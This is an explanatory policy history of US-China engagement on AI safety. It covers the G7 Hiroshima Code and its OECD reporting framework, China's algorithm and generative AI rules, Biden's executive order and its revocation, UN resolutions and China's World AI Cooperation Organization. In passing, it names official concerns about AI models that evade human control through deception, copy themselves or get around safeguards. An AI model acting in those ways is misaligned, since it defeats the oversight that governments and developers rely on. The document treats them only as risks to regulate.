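# US-China Talks on AI Safety and Regulation: Hiroshima, Bletchley, the 2023 APEC Summit and What Followed

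## Where the United States and China stood on AI in 2023

Since 2023 the governments of the United States and China have tried, on and off, to deal with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) together. In May 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began work on AI rules at Hiroshima without China. In November both countries endorsed the same declaration at a British summit at Bletchley Park. Two weeks later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and promised talks between their governments. In 2026 the two sides agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

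### Why AI risk seemed to need both countries

American and Chinese companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI. Biden's executive order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), suggests what worried US officials about such models. It singles out models that could evade human control through deception, find and exploit software flaws across many targets, or help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

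Harm of this kind crosses borders. A pathogen designed with help from a Chinese model would not stay in China, and criminals could use an American model to attack a Chinese hospital. Safeguards in one country also lose much of their value if people can get an equally capable model without safeguards from the other. But a government that slows its own companies has to worry that its rival will take the lead. Biden's order called for federal agencies both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

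The argument establishes a shared interest in avoiding accidents and misuse. Whether negotiation serves that interest well is a separate and contested matter.

### Talks, readouts and the ladder of commitments

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In official talks, or Track 1, delegates speak for their governments and can commit them. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scholars, former officials or company staff, who can explore ideas that no government would yet endorse but cannot make commitments for one. Track 1.5 talks include serving officials alongside these unofficial participants.

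Unofficial talks with China may be a reasonable substitute for official ones. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) found that Xi and other top leaders gave general direction at most on the country's first two AI regulations. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy staff at technology companies supplied much of the content. They also read widely in foreign debates, including the one over New York City's algorithmic transparency requirements, and Sheehan concludes that this gives Americans a channel for engagement and even influence. However, the evidence comes from rules about online content and working conditions, and Chinese officials who decide on military AI or frontier models may listen to fewer people.

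Each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, after an official meeting. The governments do not negotiate these texts, so one readout may contain a promise that the other omits. A joint statement is better evidence of agreement because both governments have accepted its wording.

International agreements differ in how much they bind. The weakest is the shared statement, in which governments endorse principles or name common concerns without taking on specific duties. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is weaker still, since one government wrote it alone. A voluntary code is stronger than a shared statement because it lists practices that companies or governments promise to follow, though there is no legal penalty if they do not. None of the three events of 2023 produced a treaty, which binds its parties under international law and in the United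 States normally needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

Some useful steps don't fit neatly on this ladder. Hotlines and promises of advance notice, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, don't limit either side's technology, but they lower the risk that one side will misread the other.

### China's binding rules

By the summer of 2023 China had issued three sets of binding rules on AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led the work on all three.

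The earliest set of rules covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news feed or an online shop. The CAC and three other agencies signed it on 31 December 2021, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules (in English, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022) require companies to favour content that fits "mainstream value orientations", let users switch off personalised recommendations, and protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns. Sheehan recounts that the worker protections followed a public outcry over a 2020 magazine article about food delivery workers.

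These rules also created the filing requirement that China's later AI rules build on. It covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that can shape what the public thinks or does. The provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment report through a government system within ten working days of starting the service. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to accept the filing and issue a number, which the provider must display on its website or app. The provider must also conduct a security assessment. Fines for failing to file are small, between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, but regulators can also order a service to suspend updates.

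The next set of rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023, covers synthetic media ("deep synthesis" in the Chinese term), meaning text, images, sound and video that software generates or alters. According to AGORA's translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), providers must mark all such content and add a conspicuous label where it might mislead the public. They must also verify users' real identities and review both user inputs and the resulting output. The filing requirement now extends to companies that supply the underlying technology. App stores must check that a service has filed and act against those that break the rules, for instance by refusing to list them, which is probably a bigger threat to a consumer product than the fine.

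The CAC then turned to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It published draft measures in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other regulators on 10 July, as the Library of Congress noted in *China* (2023). The measures, still titled "interim", apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. On paper, they left the filing duty unchanged, so a provider whose service could influence public opinion still had to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm.

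Practice turned out differently, and scholars disagree about whether it amounted to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms merely register their security assessments and need no licence before launch. Sheehan holds that regulators began to treat registration like licensing by refusing to accept it until a model satisfied them. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise tried to settle the matter by reading the official documents and interviewing Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024.

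The lawyers described two parallel filings. The original algorithm filing is largely a formality, but the authorities usually want a second filing for generative AI products open to the public. For this one, the company submits its internal test results, its list of blocked keywords and other documents, and sets up accounts so officials can test the model before release. If the answers do not satisfy the CAC, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. No company formally fails, but repeating these tests can take a long time. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process.

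Bit Wise notes that the sources contradict each other in places and that the procedure kept changing. For public chatbots, though, the evidence favours Sheehan's reading that the state sees the model before the public does and can keep it offline. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected officials to prioritise political and other content controls, and no official account of the tests exists. China therefore had a working system of pre-release checks at the time of these talks, but there is little sign that it was built to catch the dangers on Biden's list.

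### American promises and an order that did not last

The United States had no comparable regulations in mid-2023, and the White House relied on promises from companies instead. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments, set out in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft. They also made commitments on reporting flaws, marking AI-generated content, publishing reports on what their systems can and cannot do, researching harms to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer.

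Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments on 12 September, bringing the total to fifteen, none of them Chinese. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". The White House had consulted 20 governments on the text, including those of Australia and the United Arab Emirates, but not China's.

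On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its main tool for frontier AI was a reporting requirement. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a potentially dangerous model. The company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model weights and how it protected them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

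Reporting requirements were based on computing power until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. The threshold for a model was 10^26 operations during training, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at full speed, a cluster of that size would take just under twelve days to reach the general threshold for a model.

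Biden's order called for work with competitors, but it also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order does not name China, but the rules would have covered Chinese developers renting American computers.

Both countries wanted AI-generated content marked and wanted tests before release, but their rules applied at different stages and used different criteria. A Chinese company's obligations mostly began when it offered a service to the public, and depended on the service's influence over public opinion. An American company had to report during training, or even at the planning stage, if the computation was large enough. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a very powerful model for internal use without going through the filing process, while an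 American start-up could release a small chatbot to millions of people without having to report to the Commerce Department under the order's initial criteria.

American policy was also easier to undo. A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, less than fifteen months after it was issued (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

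At the end of 2026, the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments from AI companies, while several states, including California, have passed binding laws for developers of the largest models. China has kept its filing system and is preparing further AI legislation.

### Relations at the start of 2023

The two governments were barely talking when 2023 began. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, the self-ruled island that China claims as its own. Beijing, which objects to official contact between Taiwan and foreign governments, announced sanctions on Pelosi and her immediate family, as DW reported in *China imposes sanctions on Nancy Pelosi after Taiwan visit* (2022).

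China also cut some of its channels of communication with the United States. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), issued on 5 August, listed eight measures. China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in which the two armed forces discuss how to avoid accidents at sea. It suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on illegal migration, criminal cases, transnational crime and narcotics.

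AI was not on the list because the two governments had no standing official dialogue on it to cut. But Beijing had given up talks on climate change, a danger both countries share, and maritime meetings meant to prevent accidents, all to protest against something unrelated. A channel on AI safety would have no obvious protection from the same treatment.

Washington's export controls on advanced chips, imposed that October, became another source of dispute. In November, however, Biden and Xi met in Indonesia and agreed that Secretary of State Antony Blinken would visit Beijing. It would have been the first high-profile trip there by a senior US diplomat since 2018, according to Semafor.

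On 3 February 2023, hours before Blinken was due to leave for China, the State Department postponed his trip because a Chinese balloon was drifting over the United States. China said the balloon was for weather research (DW, *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon*, 2023), while the Pentagon said it was collecting information on military sites. Biden had already ordered the military to bring it down, but commanders waited until it was over water so that no one would be hurt. A fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February (Garamone, *F-22 Safely Shoots Down Chinese Spy Balloon Off South Carolina Coast*, 2023). China's foreign ministry called this an "obvious overreaction" (Axios, *Chinese balloon shot down over Atlantic Ocean by U.S*, 2023).

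Neither side ruled out the visit. According to an American official cited by Fortune (2023), Blinken had told Wang Yi, the senior Chinese diplomat, that it could go ahead "at the earliest opportunity when conditions allow". It had still not taken place when G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May.

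## The G7 Hiroshima process: rules written without China

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. Its leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and told their ministers to work out a common approach to advanced AI, which they called the Hiroshima AI Process. China has never belonged to the G7 and did not participate in the process.

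### From the summit to the Code

G7 ministers issued a statement on 7 September. The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two documents on 30 October, the day Biden signed the executive order on AI. The International Guiding Principles set out eleven points for organisations developing advanced AI, and the International Code of Conduct turns them into more detailed actions.

American companies had already promised much of what the Code contains. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the Code as building on the White House commitments of that July and extending them beyond the United States. This overlap probably helps explain how seven governments agreed on it in just over five months.

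### What the Code asks of a company

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers companies voluntary guidance while governments develop more lasting rules. It covers "the most advanced AI systems" but, unlike Biden's order, sets no threshold of computing power, so each company can decide whether its systems count.

The Code's most detailed action concerns testing. Developers should look for risks throughout a system's life, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should test in secure environments and keep records of the data and decisions behind each system. The risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the discovery of software flaws for cyberattacks, control of critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other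 models. The list is close to the one in Biden's order. But companies commit only to "devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", and the Code does not specify how thorough a test must be or what result should stop a release. The nearest thing to a prohibition is in the preamble, which states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The Code does not specify who decides which risks are substantial.

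After release, companies should monitor their systems for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The Code encourages them to help outsiders report flaws, for example by offering prizes. Companies should also share information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other developers, governments, civil society and academics, though again only "as appropriate". The Code sets no deadline for reporting a serious incident and doesn't specify an office to notify.

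The wording on public reporting is firmer. Companies should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, though they decide which releases are significant. Each report should give details of their safety evaluations, the system's limitations and the results of red-teaming. Companies should also disclose their policies for managing risk.

The Code is fairly concrete on security. Companies should keep model weights in a secure environment with limited access, assess their cybersecurity risks, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Companies would have commercial reasons to take these steps anyway, since the weights are among their most valuable property.

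Under the Code, developers should use watermarks or similar techniques to let users identify AI-generated content, but only "where technically feasible". The information attached to the content should identify the model or service that made it, but need not identify the user. China's rules on synthetic media are much stricter, requiring both marking and real-name checks. A Chinese company that obeyed them would go beyond the Code on marking but fall short of it on privacy.

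The remaining actions are less specific. Under the Code, companies should prioritise research on safety and societal harms, and develop AI for problems such as climate change, health and education. The Code also encourages them to contribute to international technical standards and take appropriate measures on data quality, privacy and copyright. It sets no level of research spending and does not require companies to adopt any particular standard.

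A Chinese company would have little technical difficulty accepting these eleven actions, but the politics are harder. Under the preamble, organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that "undermine democratic values", and the action on testing lists threats to those values among the risks to examine. China's rules on recommendation algorithms instead require companies to favour "mainstream value orientations". A Chinese company could test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons under either system, but it could hardly promise publicly to uphold democracy as the G7 understands it.

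### A wider circle of supporters

The G7 first widened the process by adding guiding principles for everyone involved in AI, including organisations that only deploy or use it. On 1 December 2023 its digital ministers adopted a Comprehensive Policy Framework that combined these principles with the Code, and the leaders endorsed it five days later. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* calls the framework the first policy package on AI that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on.

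Japan then looked for support outside the G7. On 2 May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions (Fortune, 2024). *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and the European Union as members in October 2025. The list includes the United States and India but not China. A parallel group for companies and other organisations, the Partners' Community, included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but no Chinese company. By March 2026 the Friends Group had grown to 66 countries and regions, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), though only 34 took part in that month's meeting in Tokyo.

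Membership requires very little of a government. Members support "the spirit" of the process, and the action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced in Tokyo consists of voluntary workshops, seminars, training and studies. The size of the group is therefore weak evidence that governments are applying the Code. Its membership does show that Japan could interest countries well beyond the G7's usual partners, including Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam.

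### Reports to the OECD

In the Code, the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring whether companies follow it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 gave this job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries that sets economic standards. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names 17 organisations that advised on the design, all from G7 countries, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral.

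The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, more than 15 months after the Code. A company answers questions (39 in the original version) on topics such as how it tests for risks, secures its systems and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The OECD checks that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. It does not check whether the answers are true. It can remove a company from its public listing for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report, but someone else would first have to discover the problem.

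The first round produced 25 reports, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that filed. By 19 November 2026 the OECD's public list had 35 reports for 2026, nearly half of them from organisations that had filed in the first round. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again, and Google apparently did too. The Canadian developer Cohere filed for the first time.

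No company based in China has filed in either round. Some important Western developers have also never filed a report, including Meta and Mistral, which both helped to design the framework, and Elon Musk's xAI. By May 2026, Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version of the framework.

### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) concluded from the first 20 reports that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how models behave. That may well be right, but the conclusion rests on companies' unchecked descriptions of themselves, and companies with weak practices had little reason to volunteer.

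Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, were more critical. They reviewed 24 first-round reports, surveyed people working in AI (110 responded) and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare, because some described particular models and others described company-wide policy. Most organisations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge how well these worked.

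Bogen and colleagues also found that some developers of the most capable models relied heavily on links to their own policies and were vague about how those policies work in practice. Companies under the most public scrutiny may therefore give less detail than they could. The vagueness was partly due to the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. Writing a report could still help companies find gaps and settle who was responsible for what.

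Making the reports comparable would probably meet resistance. Bogen and colleagues recount that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the participating organisations and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, and that the idea drew objections. A company that expects a bad score can also stop filing.

Companies left to choose which risks they discuss may also cover some far more than others. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hiroshima framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. The study examined other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, roughly the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample excludes several leading developers that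 were not listed on a stock exchange, so the figures do not represent all leading developers. They do suggest that governments will learn least from open-ended disclosure about the dangers that drew the United States and China to AI safety.

### The process in 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. It has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only deploy them, and it takes account of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The OECD (2026) mainly wanted to attract small and medium-sized firms, and this has partly worked. Ten of the 35 reports for 2026 come from France, which had none in the first round, and the newcomers include the Paris transport operator. Reporting is now more widespread, but this does little for frontier safety while Meta and xAI stay out.

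The G7 has put more weight on the use of AI. In June 2025 its leaders launched an "AI Adoption Roadmap", in which the Hiroshima process is meant to build public trust, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The center, an American non-profit that belongs to the Partners' Community, has urged the G7 to turn its voluntary principles into enforceable law, but no G7 text has done so.

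The process has nonetheless outlasted Biden's executive order. The United States was still a member of the Friends Group nine months after Trump revoked the order, and American companies have kept filing reports. A likely reason is that the arrangement requires little of Washington.

### Starting with allies

Officials seem to have said little in public about China's absence, and neither the Code nor the Friends Group's action plan mentions China. Kishida came closest to explaining the choice of partners in a May 2024 speech to OECD ministers, in which he invited countries to collaborate "as nations united by a common purpose". Nordot (2024) carried the speech in a report on "like-minded nations". China had published its own proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023.

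One argument for starting with allies is speed. The G7 already had a working group and a habit of drafting together, and Japan, which held the presidency, wanted a result. Negotiating a text with China would have taken much longer while Washington and Beijing were only beginning to repair their relations, and the reference to democratic values would probably have been dropped. Most of the leading AI developers of 2023 were also based in G7 countries, so a code for American companies could do some good even if Chinese companies ignored it.

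However, the G7 gained less from moving quickly than it seems to have. It produced a text in five months, then took 15 more to open a reporting system with no verification. A slower negotiation with China might have produced something equally weak, or nothing, but that should be compared with the modest amount the Code has achieved since.

Shared values would be a stronger argument if the agreement were binding. Governments that trust each other's courts and regulators can rely on each other to enforce common rules, but the Code has no rules to enforce. Japan also did not apply a strict test of values when it expanded the Friends Group to include Laos and Vietnam, which are one-party communist states. China had also shown that it could accept general principles on AI in a wider forum. In 2019, G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's *Recommendation of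 the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

The main objection is that China has no reason to follow a code it did not help to write. Many participants at the Bletchley summit, which China attended, took a similar view of AI governance in general. They agreed that the risks of frontier AI require countries to "look beyond traditional groupings" and work with those whose views and interests may differ, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The same summary records an expectation that the Hiroshima principles and Code would become a baseline for frontier developers. It is hard to see how they could become a baseline for Chinese developers, whose government had no say in either.

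Meta and Mistral had a say in the reporting framework but have not used it, so helping to write the rules does not fully explain who complies. Companies face no penalty for staying out and gain only a listing on a website for taking part, so they need some other reason to report, such as pressure from customers or regulators. Including Beijing in the negotiations would not have created that reason unless China's regulators had then told companies to take part, which they have the power to do.

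Chinese companies also face a more practical obstacle, because only organisations based in certain countries can file a report and appear on the OECD's list. The country must belong to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group now run with the OECD, or adhere to the 2019 Recommendation. China belongs to neither body. It did not sign the Recommendation in 2019, as Agence Europe reported at the time, and it was not among the eight non-members that the OECD (2024) listed as adherents in December 2023. The version 2.0 pilot kept the same eligibility rule. A subsidiary in Singapore, which does adhere, might qualify, but none of the big Chinese developers has filed that way. Any Chinese company could still pledge to follow the Code's eleven actions, because the Code itself has no nationality test.

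The rule may not have been aimed at China. Bogen and colleagues count 13 members of the Friends Group whose companies it also shuts out, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. They recommend opening the framework to all members, which would still exclude China.

This later restriction is harder to defend than the decision to draft the Code among allies. In their reports, Chinese developers would publicly state how they test for dangerous capabilities, and foreign governments and researchers could compare those reports with American ones. The main drawback is that Chinese companies could gain respectability from a listing based on unchecked claims, but American companies can already do that, and the OECD says a listing is not an endorsement.

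China could remove the obstacle itself by adhering to the Recommendation, which is open to countries outside the OECD. Joining GPAI, by contrast, requires the consent of every existing member, including the United States. Adhering would commit China politically, though not legally, to principles that include respect for democratic values and human rights. In return, its companies would become eligible to answer a questionnaire, which is a weak incentive for a government with its own AI governance initiative.

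## China's own proposals for governing AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit and twelve days before the G7 published its Code. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), he did so at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing of countries involved in China's overseas infrastructure programme. China then sent the text to the United Nations in its Permanent Representative's *Letter dated 23 October 2023* (2023). The audience in both places was largely governments that had no part in the Hiroshima process.

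### What the Initiative proposes

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has eleven points, as the Hiroshima Code does, but most of them concern governments rather than companies. It says that every country, whatever its "size, strength, or social system", should have an equal right to develop and use AI. Governments should not form exclusive groups to hold others back, or disrupt the supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". AI should always remain under human control, and governments should sort systems by risk level and manage each level differently. The last point supports discussions at the UN on a new international institution to govern AI.

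The Initiative contains no deadlines and no means of checking compliance. Most of its technical safeguards match those in the Hiroshima Code, but its provisions on politics and trade differ.

| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative | Hiroshima Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A testing system based on risk levels | Tests throughout a system's life, with a list of dangers to look for | Overlap; the Code is more specific |
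| Human control | AI always remains under human control | Developers look for models that copy themselves or train others | Overlap in aim |
| Records | People can review, monitor and trace AI systems | Developers record the data and decisions behind each system | Overlap |
| Privacy | Protection of personal data in research and use | "Appropriate" measures on privacy | Overlap |
| Social benefit | AI for climate and biodiversity | AI for climate, health and education | Overlap |
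| Public reporting | Nothing | A report for each significant release | Only in the Code |
| Marking AI content | Nothing, though it opposes disinformation | Watermarks where feasible | Only in the Code |
| Military AI | Prudence, especially from major countries | Nothing | Only in the Initiative |
| Access to models | Open-source release | Model weights kept secure | Partial conflict |
| Political values | Respect for each state's sovereignty and laws | No harm to democratic values | Conflict |
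| Trade | No barriers or coercive measures | Nothing | Conflict with US policy, not with the Code |
| Forum | The UN | The G7, with reports to the OECD | Conflict |

A developer that followed the Code's provisions on testing and record-keeping would satisfy most of the Initiative's recommendations for AI developers. Following the Initiative would not be enough to satisfy the Code, because the Initiative names few specific dangers beyond misuse by terrorists and criminals. The Initiative is also vaguer than China's own binding rules. Beijing could have offered those rules as a model for other countries, but general principles were probably easier for a wide range of governments to accept.

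The Initiative lists democracy and freedom among "humanity's common values", so the disagreement is more about who interprets these values than about the words themselves. Under the Initiative, a company selling AI abroad must strictly obey local law, even if that law requires censorship. A chatbot that censors as local law requires could therefore comply with the Initiative but arguably breach the preamble of the Code.

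The two texts favor different policies on open models but do not quite contradict each other. The Code covers how a company protects the weights it holds and does not forbid publishing them. Still, a government worried about theft of model weights will find it hard to promote their free release, and governments have less reason to worry about theft when their companies give the weights away.

The passage on trade matters most for relations with Washington. American chip controls were a year old when Xi spoke, and no US administration could endorse a text against "unilateral coercive measures" without repudiating those controls. Washington had no need to refuse any of the safety points, so an agreement was possible if China was willing to leave out its complaint about trade or accept softer wording.

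### Two resolutions at the United Nations

China and the United States both accepted softer wording in 2024. On 21 March the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI. The United States led the work on it, and Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that more than 120 other states backed the text. Fortune (2024) reported 123 co-sponsors, including China. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and respect for human rights in its design and use. It also ties AI to the UN's development goals for 2030 and calls for equitable access, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in an international law journal.

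The Assembly adopted a second resolution on 1 July. China introduced the text, which aims to close gaps in AI between and within countries, mainly by building up the abilities of developing ones (JURIST, *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap*, 2024). It had more than 140 sponsors (ABC News, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*). Bloomberg (2024) reported that the United States was one of them and called the non-binding text "largely symbolic".

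Each government had thus co-sponsored the other's resolution. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two texts complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role. The drafting also suggests some compromise. The American text included development, and the Chinese one stresses ethics and human rights, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law.

The Chinese resolution also calls for a fair business environment and encourages various stakeholders to reduce technology barriers. This is a mild version of the complaint in the Initiative, and Washington could sign it because it contains no accusation against any country and requires no change to chip controls. The two resolutions are good evidence that American and Chinese diplomats could still agree on a text about AI in 2024, but not that they agreed on chips or frontier safety, since neither government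 had to do anything differently.

### From an action plan to an organisation

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China should help the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) strengthen its technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) read this as part of a broader party strategy. On 26 July Premier Li Qiang presented the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan describes AI as a possible "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks.

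In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) counts thirteen points in the plan, covering safety, sustainable development, data standards and infrastructure such as computing power and data centres. Under the plan, the UN would be the "main channel" for governing AI. Li also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

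For almost a year no country publicly announced that it would join. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) shows that Beijing was still inviting members in June 2026. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

### Members, powers and money

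No major Western democracy signed the treaty establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to *More Countries Sign the Agreement Establishing WAICO* (2026, in Chinese) by China's state broadcaster, CCTV. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, according to Cao and Sun's *More Countries Welcome to Join WAICO* (2026, in Chinese).

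The group includes autocracies, but also Brazil and Indonesia, which are among the world's largest democracies. Members did not have to turn away from the G7 to join, as Indonesia, Laos and Vietnam also belong to the Hiroshima Friends Group.

Signing the agreement did not bring the organisation into operation. China became the first member to approve the agreement on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), its legislature. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, as Kazakov (2026) reported in *Agreement on Creating a World AI Cooperation Organization Adopted* (in Russian). Between those dates, China's foreign ministry was still describing the start of actual operations as work to be done.

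*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. The agreement also covers the organisation's structure, decision-making and membership. CCTV News' *WAICO Will Focus on Three Areas of Work* (2026, in Chinese) calls the organisation a platform for exchange and cooperation, and adds that joining places no "unnecessary" limits on a member's AI development or its dealings with other countries. None of these official accounts mentions a power to inspect, penalise or make binding rules.

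WAICO is meant to work in three areas. The first is training and joint research for developing countries. The second is matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source projects. The third is supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists safe and ethical AI among the objectives, but the three areas do not include the guidelines that Ma put first in 2025. The emphasis seems to have moved from writing rules to spreading technology.

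Little is known about the funding, according to Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), in the institute's August collection of expert comments, *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Xi did pledge, on China's own behalf, 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, which would be useful but would not by itself close any gap between countries. Blablová also mentions promised regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings.

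In the 2023 Initiative, China supported talks within the UN framework about an institution to govern AI. WAICO, which China founded three years later, is outside the UN system, although it professes loyalty to the UN Charter. A UN institution would have needed the support, or at least the tolerance, of governments that disagree with Beijing. By founding its own organisation, China could start with willing governments and put the headquarters in Shanghai.

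### An offer to the excluded, or a bid for influence

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres described it as a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and argued that every nation needs a seat at the table, while Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership. All three statements come from Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and Xinhua, as a state news agency, had good reason to choose the most favorable remarks. But the underlying complaint is fair. Economic Daily argues in *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026, in Chinese) that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance, and the Hiroshima process supports this claim. Indonesia, which signed on to WAICO as a founder in Shanghai, may support the G7's Code, but its companies cannot file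 reports under it.

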